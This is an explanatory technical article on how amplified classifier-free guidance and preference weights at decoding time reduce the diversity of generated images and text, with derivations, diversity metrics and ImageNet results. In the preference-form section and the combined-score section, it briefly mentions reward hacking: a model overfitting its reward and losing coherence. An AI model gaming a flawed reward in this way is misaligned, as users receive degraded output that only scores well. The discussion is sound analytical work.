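# How amplified guidance, preference and safety weights at decoding time reduce the diversity of generated images and text

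## What a guidance weight does to a probability distribution

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) steers a generative model while it produces an output. At every step, the sampling program computes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without it, then multiplies the difference between them by the guidance weight. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method for image generators, where it is now the standard control on how closely a picture follows its prompt. A weight above one makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but typically makes the pictures for any one prompt less diverse, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) notes in its summary of the method.

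Language models allow the same operation. The two predictions can again come from one model with and without its prompt, or they can come from a reference model and a copy of it that developers have trained further on human preferences. Exaggerating the difference between those two models' predictions pushes the text further in the direction of the preference training, for example towards helpfulness or towards refusing dangerous requests. The algebra is the same in all these cases, and part of the effect on diversity follows from the algebra alone.

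### Sampling images and sampling text

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Developers add random Gaussian noise to real images and train a neural network to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean image remains. Ho and Salimans used between 128 and 1,024 steps. Up to a negative scale factor, the predicted noise also estimates the score, which is the gradient of the noisy image's log-probability. The score gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the log-probability fastest, so each step moves the image towards more probable images. A conditional model also receives a class label or a text prompt, and its score points towards images that are probable given that input.

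Most language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the network outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The sampler draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and normalising. When T is below one, likely tokens become more probable and unlikely ones less probable. As T approaches zero, the sampler almost always returns the most likely token.

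Entropy condenses the spread of a distribution into one number:

H = −Σ p(x) · log p(x)

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely, so three equally likely outcomes give 1.10 nats. The entropy of all the outputs a model might give to a single prompt is the simplest measure of within-prompt diversity.

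### The tilted distribution

Let p(x) be the probability of an output x without the condition and p(x|c) its probability with the condition c. Guidance with weight γ aims at the distribution

p_γ(x|c) ∝ p(x) · ( p(x|c) / p(x) )^γ

where the sign ∝ means that a constant rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the tilted distribution. At γ = 0 the ratio drops out and the unconditional distribution remains. At γ = 1 the p(x) terms cancel and leave the ordinary conditional distribution. Values between zero and one weaken the influence of the condition, and values above one amplify it. An output that the prompt makes four times as likely gains a factor of 4 at γ = 1, a factor of 16 at γ = 2 and a factor of 1,024 at γ = 5. An output that the prompt makes less likely shrinks just as relentlessly.

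There are two ways to obtain the ratio. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol, who proposed classifier guidance in 2021, trained a separate image classifier to estimate p(c|x), the probability that an image x belongs to class c. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) equals p(x|c)·p(c)/p(x), and since p(c) is the same for every image, the classifier gives the ratio up to a constant factor. At each denoising step, the sampler multiplies the gradient of the classifier's log-probability by the weight and adds the result to the diffusion model's score. The drawback is that this method needs an extra classifier that works on noisy images, so a standard pre-trained one is not suitable. Ho and Salimans also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it, and might raise classifier-based quality scores for that reason alone.

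CFG gets the ratio from the generative model itself. During training Ho and Salimans replaced the label with a blank at random, in 10, 20 or 50 per cent of cases, so that one network learned both the conditional and the unconditional prediction. At sampling time they ran the network twice per step and combined the results:

guided prediction = unconditional + γ · (conditional − unconditional)

Since the score is the gradient of a log-probability, the difference in brackets estimates the gradient of log p(x|c) − log p(x), the logarithm of the same ratio. Ho and Salimans write the weight as w, with w = 0 for plain conditional sampling, so γ = 1 + w, and their strongest setting, w = 4, is γ = 5. They caution that a neural network's output need not be the gradient of any function, and that the estimated difference is in general not the gradient of any actual classifier. Even with perfect scores,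 the tilted formula describes the score at each noise level, not the distribution of the finished samples, as *Cola2* (2026) points out after deriving the formula from Bayes' rule.

Guidance for text needs no special training, because a language model can predict continuations with or without the prompt. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applies the combination above to the log-probabilities of the next token and then samples from the result. The formula accepts any pair of distributions, so the starting point need not be unconditional. The same paper shows that the model can instead start from a "negative prompt", a text the user wants the output to move away from. Autoguidance makes a similar substitution for images by using a weaker conditional model in place of the unconditional one, and *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under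 Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in its analysis.

### The preference form

For preference-trained language models the pair is the reference model π_ref and the trained model π, and the preference weight λ plays the part of γ:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π(y) / π_ref(y) )^λ

Here y is a whole response to some fixed prompt. At λ = 0 this is the reference model and at λ = 1 the trained one. What a weight above one means becomes clear from the objective that preference training usually pursues. Developers have a reward R(y), a score that stands for human approval, and look for the distribution that maximises

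mean reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement, which is meant to keep the model from losing what it learned earlier as it is optimized for reward.

The objective has an exact solution,

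π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

with Z the normalising constant. One can check this by solving for R and substituting it back: the objective turns into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β), which is largest when π equals π_β. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log( π_β(y) / π_ref(y) ) = R(y)/β − log Z

The log-ratio between an ideally trained model and its reference is the reward R(y) divided by the training penalty β, plus a constant. Multiplying the log-ratio by λ changes the exponent to λR(y)/β, and the constant disappears in the normalisation. This gives exactly the solution that training with penalty β/λ would have reached. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and use it to try different penalties without retraining. They apply the weight token by token, which is an approximation.

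A weight of 2 therefore imitates training with half the penalty, and a weight of 10 imitates training with a tenth of it. Amplification also carries the known risk of a small penalty, which Liu and colleagues call reward hacking. The model overfits the reward and loses coherence or drifts off topic. The correspondence is exact only for a model that has reached the optimum. Real training stops short of it, so the log-ratio also contains any other changes that training made, including unintended ones, and λ multiplies those too.

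For any finite weight, the closed form π_β gives non-zero probability to every response that the reference model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of some or most of the variation in outputs. This is a weak guarantee of diversity, because a response with a probability of one in a billion still counts as preserved.

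### What must rise and what need not fall

Write r(x) for the log-ratio, log( p(x|c) / p(x) ), or its preference counterpart. The logarithm of the tilted distribution is then

log p_γ(x|c) = log p(x) + γ·r(x) − ψ(γ)

where ψ(γ) is the logarithm of the normalising constant. Its derivative with respect to γ is the mean of r under the current distribution. A small increase in γ therefore changes the log-probability of an output by r(x) minus that mean, in proportion to the increase. Outputs with an above-average log-ratio gain probability and the others lose it.

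The effect on the mean log-ratio follows in one line, by weighting each output's r with its change in probability and adding up:

d(mean r)/dγ = Var(r)

with the variance taken under p_γ. Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020), in *All in the Exponential Family*, state this for weights between zero and one, in work on estimating the likelihood of data under latent-variable models. Nothing in the derivation requires the weight to stay below one, as long as the normalising constant is finite. A variance cannot be negative, so a higher weight never lowers the mean log-ratio, and raises it whenever the two starting distributions differ on outputs that can occur.

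In the preference form, the same calculation shows that the mean reward rises with λ at the rate Var(R)/β. *DreOPD* (2026) derives this result for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. The result applies only to the reward that training optimised, so if that reward is a flawed proxy for helpfulness, the proof does not establish that helpfulness also rises.

Entropy behaves differently. Its rate of change is minus the covariance between r and log p_γ, and substituting the expression for log p_γ splits this into two parts:

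dH/dγ = −γ · Var(r) − Cov(r, log p)

The first part is never positive for a positive weight, and its magnitude grows with γ if the variance doesn't fall too much. The second can have either sign. When the condition favours outputs that were already common without it, the covariance is positive and both parts lower entropy. When the condition favours outputs that were rare, the covariance is negative and the second part raises entropy, which can outweigh the first part for a while as γ increases.

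The formula is a special case of a rule familiar from reinforcement learning for language models. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the rule that a small change to the logits changes the entropy by minus the covariance between the log-probabilities and the logit changes. Raising γ slightly adds a small multiple of r to every logit, which gives the expression above. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) traces the covariance account of entropy loss in such training to Cui and colleagues (2025). *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* (2020) gives a version for paths between two distributions, close to the one needed here.

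The KL divergence from the starting distribution has no such ambiguity. It grows at the rate γ·Var(r), which follows from an identity in *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) that equates the divergence with γ times the mean log-ratio, minus ψ(γ). But a distribution can move away from its starting point by narrowing or by shifting towards outputs that used to be rare. The KL divergence combines the two, so a large value is not by itself evidence of lost diversity.

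*Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* also includes Grosse and colleagues' result that the tilted distribution minimises (1 − γ) times the KL divergence to the unconditional distribution plus γ times the KL divergence to the conditional one. When γ is between zero and one, the minimiser is a compromise between the two distributions. When γ is above one, the first coefficient is negative, so the minimiser stays near the conditional distribution while moving away from the unconditional one. Ho and Salimans reached much the same intuition from the scores, that guidance raises a sample's conditional likelihood and lowers its unconditional likelihood.

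### A three-item illustration

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the algebra. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, A, B and C. Their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the prompt, and 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 without it. The ratios of the probabilities with the prompt to those without it are about 0.78 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. A is the most likely output in both cases, but the prompt lowers its probability and raises B's the most.

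| Sampling rule | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Mean log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, γ = 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Conditional, γ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Guided, γ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Guided, γ = 5 | 0.005 | 0.965 | 0.030 | 0.17 | 1.36 |
| Conditional at temperature 1/5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 makes the outputs more varied. At γ = 1 the variance part of the entropy formula contributes −0.45 and the covariance part +0.85, so entropy rises at about 0.41 nats per unit of weight. It rises because A, which had most of the probability, is losing it, which makes the distribution more even. Entropy peaks at 0.99 nats near γ = 1.8. By γ = 2 the two parts are −1.13 and +0.99, so entropy is falling, and at about γ = 2.6 it is back to its value under plain conditional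 sampling. At γ = 5 almost every sample is B. The mean log-ratio rises throughout, towards its upper limit of log 4, or 1.39.

The same table applies to the preference form if 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 are the reference model's probabilities and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the trained model's. B then has the highest reward, but the trained model still gives it only one time in five because training penalizes departures from the reference. If the penalty coefficient in training was 0.1, a weight of 5 reproduces the optimum for a coefficient of 0.02, which makes the penalty so small that B's reward outweighs it for almost any departure from the reference.

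Guidance can favor different outputs from low-temperature sampling, although people often describe it as a form of that method. Ho and Salimans recount that classifier guidance was a substitute for lowering the temperature of a diffusion model, because the obvious ways of doing that, such as scaling the score or reducing the noise during sampling, gave blurry pictures. In the last row of the table, temperature 1/5 raises the conditional probabilities to the fifth power and puts nearly everything on A, the most likely output. Guidance at γ = 5 nearly eliminates A and shifts the probability to B, the output with the largest ratio. Guidance raises the mean log-ratio, while low temperature lowers it so far that the samples are less characteristic of the prompt than unconditional samples.

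When the unconditional distribution is uniform, guidance with weight γ is the same as sampling at temperature 1/γ, because the ratio is proportional to p(x|c). The covariance part of the entropy formula is then zero, so entropy can only fall. The further the unconditional distribution is from uniform, the more guidance and temperature sampling can differ. With a finite number of outputs and a single highest ratio, however, a large enough weight always concentrates the probability on that output. If several outputs tie for the highest ratio, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under p(x).

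Continuous outputs such as images follow the same pattern, which bell curves illustrate most simply. Let the unconditional distribution have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the conditional one mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The tilted distribution is also a bell curve, with mean 4γ/(1 + 3γ) and standard deviation 1/√(1 + 3γ). At γ = 5, the standard deviation is 0.25, half that of the conditional distribution, and the mean is 1.25, past the conditional peak at 1. As γ grows, the mean approaches 4/3, where the ratio of conditional to unconditional density is greatest. This time diversity falls from the start. If both curves have standard deviation 1, however, amplification moves the mean to γ without changing the width, so the samples become more extreme but remain just as varied. Ho and Salimans computed a two-dimensional example with three classes, each initially a round cloud. As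 the weight rose, each class moved away from the other two, lost its round shape and concentrated most of its probability in a smaller region.

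## How lost diversity is measured

The entropies in the three-item illustration came from a complete list of probabilities, which nobody has for a real generator. A diffusion model does not directly output the probability of a finished picture. A language model can assign a probability to any one response, but there are too many possible responses to sum over. Researchers therefore draw samples and calculate a score from them. Different scores use different definitions of what makes two outputs different, so one score can fall sharply as the guidance weight rises while another barely moves.

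### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and inside one output

Entropy splits exactly into a within-prompt and an across-prompt part. Let C be a prompt drawn at random from some list and X the output. Then

H(X) = H(X|C) + I(X;C)

H(X|C) is the average entropy of the outputs for a single prompt. The mutual information, I(X;C), measures how strongly the output depends on the prompt. A higher weight can reduce H(X|C) while increasing I(X;C), because outputs for different prompts become easier to tell apart. Their sum, H(X), may hardly change, even though a user who requests ten pictures with the same prompt now gets similar results.

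Suppose a model can generate four pictures, two of dogs and two of cats, and all four are equally likely whatever the prompt. Guidance then limits "a dog" to the two dogs and "a cat" to the two cats. Pooled over both prompts, there are still four equally likely pictures, but each prompt now gives only two. The pictures each prompt lost were wrong answers, so the loss is harmless. A within-prompt diversity score alone cannot distinguish this from the loss of one of the two dogs, so an evaluation also needs a measure of prompt adherence. A test with a single output per prompt cannot measure within-prompt diversity.

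Text can also vary within a single output. Suppose a language model returns the same 20-word sentence ten times, and all the words in the sentence are different. Each output has no repeated words, but the ten outputs together contain only 20 different words out of 200.

### Image metrics that rely on classes or real images

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change most of its values without a visible difference. Most metrics first use a pre-trained neural network to convert each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar-looking pictures have similar embeddings. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe this procedure in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. They warn that the usual embeddings, which come from networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, often behave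 unexpectedly on images very different from natural photographs.

The Inception Score uses a classifier that assigns each generated image x a probability distribution p(t|x) over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With p(t) the average of those distributions over all the images,

Inception Score = exp( mean of KL( p(t|x) ‖ p(t) ) )

The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. A generator can reach the maximum of 1,000 by repeating a single picture for each class, provided the classifier recognises each one with complete confidence. If all the pictures belong to one class and the classifier recognises them, its prediction for each picture, p(t|x), is nearly the same as its average prediction, p(t), so the score stays close to 1 however varied the pictures are. The score therefore cannot detect a loss of variety within a class.

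The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the embeddings of each set and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real (r) and generated (g) embeddings and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. In one dimension the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with the right mean and half the spread scores 0.25. So does a generator with the right spread whose mean is off by 0.5. FID mixes fidelity and diversity in this way, and a rise in the guidance weight that improves one while damaging the other can leave it unchanged. Naeem and colleagues recount a case reported by Sajjadi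 and colleagues in 2018, in which two models had similar FIDs but differed in both fidelity and diversity.

Precision and recall measure image quality and diversity separately. The version that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2019 draws a sphere around each real image's embedding, extending to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. Isolated images can distort these scores because their spheres are very large. If a generator produces some unrealistic images that are far apart, their spheres may enclose real images that it never comes close to producing, which raises its recall.

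Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage as replacements, with spheres around the real images only. Density counts how many real spheres contain each generated image, averages the count and divides by k. It can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image:

coverage = (number of real images with a generated image in their sphere) / N

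Coverage depends on both N, the number of real images, and M, the number of generated ones. Naeem and colleagues derived its expected value for a perfect generator, one whose output has the same distribution as the real images. That value is 0.969 when N = M = 10,000 and k = 5, but only about 0.38 when M is 1,000 with N and k unchanged. Scores at different guidance weights are therefore comparable only when the sample counts are equal.

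*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) applies fourteen simple tests on artificial data to six such pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics, including these two. Every metric failed many of the tests. In one test, nine of ten clusters disappear, either one after another or by all shrinking together. The shrinking is closer to what happens in the tilted distribution, since a finite weight makes outputs rare without eliminating them. Recall can miss this loss because the few samples left in a fading mode can have spheres wide enough to enclose most of the real images there. Another test replaces two clusters with one wide blob that covers both.

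That study set strict pass marks, often requiring values near 0 or 1 in extreme cases. A metric that fails them may still rank two guidance weights correctly for the same model. A more basic obstacle to measuring within-prompt diversity is that all these metrics need many real images matching the one prompt. A labelled dataset can supply these images for a class such as "school bus", but they rarely exist for a free-text prompt.

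### Comparing the samples with one another

Metrics based on the similarity between samples need no real images. The simplest is the mean pairwise feature distance, commonly 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, averaged over all pairs of samples. It takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it rises more slowly as diversity grows. If any two modes are at distance 1 and samples within a mode are identical, the expected distance between two random samples is 0.5 for two equally common modes, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

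Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this flattening. The user chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical samples. The function must be positive semidefinite, a condition that keeps the eigenvalues below from being negative. The similarities among n samples fill an n × n matrix K, and the score is

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i · log λ_i )

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n. The eigenvalues sum to one, so the formula is the exponential of an ordinary entropy. It gives the effective number of distinct samples: 1 when all are identical and n when no two have anything in common. The entropies of the three-item illustration convert in the same way. Plain conditional sampling, at 0.80 nats, has an effective number of 2.2 outputs, and guidance at γ = 5, at 0.17 nats, has 1.2.

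If ten samples fall into two modes, and samples are identical within a mode and completely dissimilar between modes, the matrix K consists of two blocks of ones with zeros elsewhere. K/10 then has only two non-zero eigenvalues, which equal each mode's share of the samples. For an even split, both eigenvalues are 0.5, the entropy is log 2 and the score is 2.00. For a nine-to-one split, they are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats and the score is 1.38.

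| Split of ten samples | Modes present | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Vendi score of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a family of variants in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), modelled on the Hill numbers that ecologists use to count species. The order sets how much rare modes matter. Order 2, 1/Σλ_i², gives them little influence. Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues, so in this example it stays at 2 until the last sample of the rarer mode is gone. Calculating several orders helps to show whether a mode has disappeared or only become rare.

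A single Vendi score still cannot show whether modes vanished or each mode shrank. Friedman and Dieng prove that for wholly dissimilar groups of samples the score of the whole is

exp( H(group shares) ) × geometric mean of the groups' own scores

with each group weighted by its share. Two equally common modes with an internal score of 2 each give 2 × 2 = 4. If one mode disappears and the other keeps its internal variety, the score is 1 × 2 = 2. If both modes survive but each shrinks to a single picture, the score is 2 × 1 = 2. When an evaluator can label the modes, reporting the two factors separately removes the ambiguity. The second kind of loss does occur in practice: Friedman and Dieng found generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, that captured every mode of a labelled dataset and were still less diverse than the data.

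The Vendi score also depends on the similarity function. Suppose ten samples are all different, but the embedding assigns every pair a similarity of 0.5 because they are all photographs of dogs. The score is then about 5.3, whereas an embedding that assigned every pair a similarity of zero would produce 10. The score also cannot exceed the number of samples, so ten samples score at most 10 even if the model has a thousand modes. Because the score uses no reference, ten different patches of noise can score as highly as ten different good pictures, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a quality metric.

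### Measuring variety in text

Language models output their next-token probabilities, so entropy is available directly. The token entropy H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position t, given the prompt and the text so far. Adding H_t over all positions and averaging over sampled responses gives the entropy of whole responses to the prompt. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert this into a branching factor,

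B = exp( H(response) / N )

where N is the response length in tokens. If generating text is like walking along a tree that forks at every token, B is the number of equally likely branches per fork that would produce the same total entropy. They estimated it from 50 samples per prompt. For long responses they replaced the exact token entropies with the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, which converge to the same average as the text gets longer. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. This cut-off lowers the entropy by itself, so it has to stay the same when the weight changes.

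Token-level measures count different wordings of the same answer as different responses. A branching factor of 1.5 over 20 tokens corresponds to about 3,300 equally likely responses, which might all give the same answer. Response length also affects the average branching factor. Yang and colleagues observed that the branching factor often declines as a response goes on, so a model can have a lower average just because it writes longer responses.

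Older text metrics measure only the wording of the samples. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. It falls when an output repeats itself and, if calculated on the pooled outputs for one prompt, also when the outputs resemble each other. In the earlier example of ten identical sentences, distinct-1 is 1.0 for each sentence and 0.1 for the pool. Longer texts reuse common words more, which lowers distinct-n even when the answers are just as varied. Yang and colleagues note that vocabulary size also distorts n-gram metrics.

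Self-BLEU compares the outputs with one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output using the others as references, then averages the results. High values mean that the outputs overlap. Two paraphrases with few words in common count as diverse under both self-BLEU and distinct-n.

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem by placing sentences with similar meanings close together. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures, including mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items were spread over them (balance) or how unlike the categories were (disparity), then checked whether each measure ranked five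 sets in the right order. Most measures did well on simulated data. On sentences from Wikipedia, however, the rank correlation between mean pairwise distance and the true order, averaged over the three properties, fell to about half its simulated value. The correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network before calculating an entropy.

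None of the 21 measures responded to only one of the three properties, so a falling score does not show whether a model has lost categories, come to favour a few of them or moved them closer together. Performance also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance tracked both variety and balance poorly with one model, tracked both reasonably well with another, and tracked only balance well with a third. An embedding trained to represent writing style could not capture diversity of meaning. The benchmark used large collections of single sentences on many topics, so its ranking may not apply to fifty long responses to one prompt.

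A more direct method is to count semantically distinct answers. A person or a language model groups the responses to one prompt by meaning, and the score is the number of groups or the exponential of the entropy of their sizes. Ten differently worded refusals therefore count as one answer. The score depends on how finely the judge distinguishes meanings, and the number of groups grows with the number of samples until no new meanings appear.

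Incoherent text can inflate almost all of these scores. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this for token entropy with continuations of "The cat". Entropy collapsed when the text became repetitive and rose well above the range of normal text when the continuation was gibberish. Random words also share few n-grams, and a judge may put each nonsensical response in its own group. A diversity score may therefore rise when a high guidance weight damages the text.

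For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is a functional measure that nonsense does not inflate. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts solves a problem. If n attempts include c correct ones, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose model A has a 50 per cent chance on each of ten problems, while model B always solves five of them and always fails the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10, model A reaches 0.999 and model B is still at 0.5, because its extra attempts only repeat earlier ones. Pass@k does not register variety among correct solutions, though, and it also rises when a model simply becomes more accurate. Guessing can inflate it too: random choices among four options succeed at least once in ten tries 94 per cent of the time.

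### Agreement with human judgement

Few studies have tested whether these metrics match the variety that people perceive. Heusel and colleagues, who introduced the image metric FID in 2017, found that it generally agrees with human judgement, according to Naeem and colleagues. But this agreement concerns overall image quality, so it does not show that people would notice the same losses of variety. Naeem and colleagues add that human ratings are an imperfect standard, because practitioners disagree about what an ideal generator is.

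Su and colleagues list several attempts to validate diversity metrics for text. Han and colleagues (2022) and Zhu and colleagues (2025) correlated metrics with human ratings of diversity, and Tevet and Berant (2021) tested metrics on more and less diverse sets of texts that they asked crowd workers to write. Human ratings are expensive to collect and feasible only for small sets. Writing quality also influences them, so well-written responses may seem more or less varied than they are. Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges instead, which is cheaper, but the result depends on the judge and its instructions. Su and colleagues leave open whether people can perceive the score differences in their own benchmark. A small drop in a Vendi score or an embedding distance is therefore weak evidence that users would see less variety.

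### Combining quality and diversity in one number

Some researchers fold the trade-off into a single score. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, steer generators towards a reward and evaluate them with a diversity-adjusted cost Q, which equals 1 for the unsteered model and is better when lower. For text,

Q = (perplexity / unsteered perplexity) × max( 1, self-BLEU / unsteered self-BLEU )

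Perplexity measures how surprising a separate language model finds the text, with low values standing for quality. The second factor penalises an increase in overlap between outputs and gives no credit for a decrease. For images,

Q = exp( −reward gain ) × max( 1, unsteered diversity / diversity )

where the gain is in standard deviations of the reward and diversity is the mean pairwise distance between image embeddings. They compute Q separately for each combination of image class and prompt before averaging, so the image version does measure within-prompt diversity.

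In both versions, a gain in quality can outweigh a loss of diversity. A reward gain of one standard deviation with half the diversity gives Q = 0.37 × 2 = 0.74, which counts as an improvement. Sargood and colleagues report a more extreme example for text. Their best-of-N baseline generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward, which in this experiment means the lowest perplexity. Raising N from 8 to 64 cut the number of distinct sequences among 256 outputs from 82 to 17, but Q improved from about 2.68 to about 2.22. Self-BLEU was already 0.91 at N = 8 and cannot exceed 1, so the diversity penalty could barely increase while perplexity kept falling. Both values of Q were still worse than the unsteered model's 1, so Q did reflect the collapse, but it was better for the more collapsed set. Sargood and colleagues also caution that Q does not guarantee fluency or exclude every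 form of reward hacking.

### A minimal protocol

To test whether a higher weight reduces diversity, an evaluator needs a list of prompts, fixed in advance, that allow many good outputs. The evaluator draws the same number of samples for every prompt at each weight. About 50 is workable, similar to the 50 responses per prompt used by Yang and colleagues and the 64 images per setting used by Sargood and colleagues. The evaluator also keeps temperature, token cut-offs, length limits and the number of denoising steps constant, because any of them can change diversity by itself.

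The weights tested should include plain conditional sampling (γ = 1, or λ = 1 in the preference form) and several values above it. Two weights are not enough, because comparing only γ = 1 with γ = 2.6 in the three-item illustration would show almost no change in entropy.

The evaluator calculates at least two diversity measures with different weaknesses for each prompt at each weight, then averages each measure across prompts. For images, these could be the Vendi score and a count of labelled modes. For text, they could be the number of distinct meanings and either self-BLEU or the branching factor. The evaluator also measures fidelity or coherence, as well as prompt adherence, and reports each separately. Plotting diversity against quality for all the weights shows how much diversity falls with each gain in quality. Resampling the prompts at random and repeating the calculation gives error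 bars for the curve.

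## What happens to images as the guidance weight rises

Guidance began as an attempt to let diffusion models trade variety for quality, as generative adversarial networks (GANs) already could. A GAN turns a random vector into a picture. Andrew Brock and colleagues found that drawing those vectors from a narrower range, known as truncation, made the pictures better but less varied. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suspected that diffusion models scored worse than GANs partly because they had no way to make this trade.

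Lowering the temperature did not work as a substitute for guidance. The images were blurry even at a temperature of 0.98, and both precision and recall were low at low temperatures, so the model lost variety without becoming more realistic.

### Precision and recall under classifier guidance

Classifier guidance worked better. In theory, its scale s corresponds to γ = s when the diffusion model is unconditional and to γ = 1 + s when the model already receives the class label.

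In theory, guiding an unconditional model with an accurate classifier at s = 1 should match ordinary conditional sampling. But the samples did not look like the intended class to people, even though the classifier gave them a probability of about 50 per cent of belonging to it. Raising s to 10 produced samples that did look like the class. On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, this improved FID from 33.0 to 12.0 and raised precision from 0.56 to 0.76, but lowered recall from 0.65 to 0.44. A weight above one can therefore partly compensate for a guidance signal that is too weak.

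With a conditional model, Dhariwal and Nichol measured a precision of 0.69 without guidance, 0.82 at s = 1 and 0.88 at s = 10. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then to 0.32. BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the time, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, so the strongest guidance gave the diffusion model roughly the GAN's balance of fidelity and diversity. At s = 1, the diffusion samples still included kinds of picture missing from the GAN's, such as close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench with nobody holding it.

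*Diffusion Models Beat GANs* plots a finer sweep, in which recall falls smoothly as precision rises. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) gives figures for a similar sweep on ImageNet with an ordinary classifier:

| Classifier scale s | Nominal γ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
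| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

As the weight rises, more recall is lost for each point of precision gained. The loss is about 1.2 points between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and about 2.7 points between γ = 2 and γ = 5. The same study repeated the sweep with a robust classifier, which is harder to fool with small changes to the pixels. Recall again fell, from 0.65 to 0.39, so adversarial effects on the classifier probably do not explain most of the loss.

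These scores pool images from all the ImageNet classes. The sampler chooses a class label before generating each image, so guidance can't make any label rarer. The lower recall therefore probably reflects less variety within classes, the closest equivalent here to within-prompt diversity.

### Classifier-free guidance on ImageNet

Ho and Salimans tested whether guidance without a classifier produces the same trade-off. They trained class-conditional ImageNet models at two resolutions and generated 50,000 images at each weight from w = 0 to w = 4 (γ = 1 to γ = 5). The table gives results for the 64×64 model with an unconditional training probability of 0.1 and for the 128×128 model with 256 denoising steps. A lower FID and a higher Inception Score are better.

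| γ | FID, 64×64 | Inception Score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | Inception Score, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
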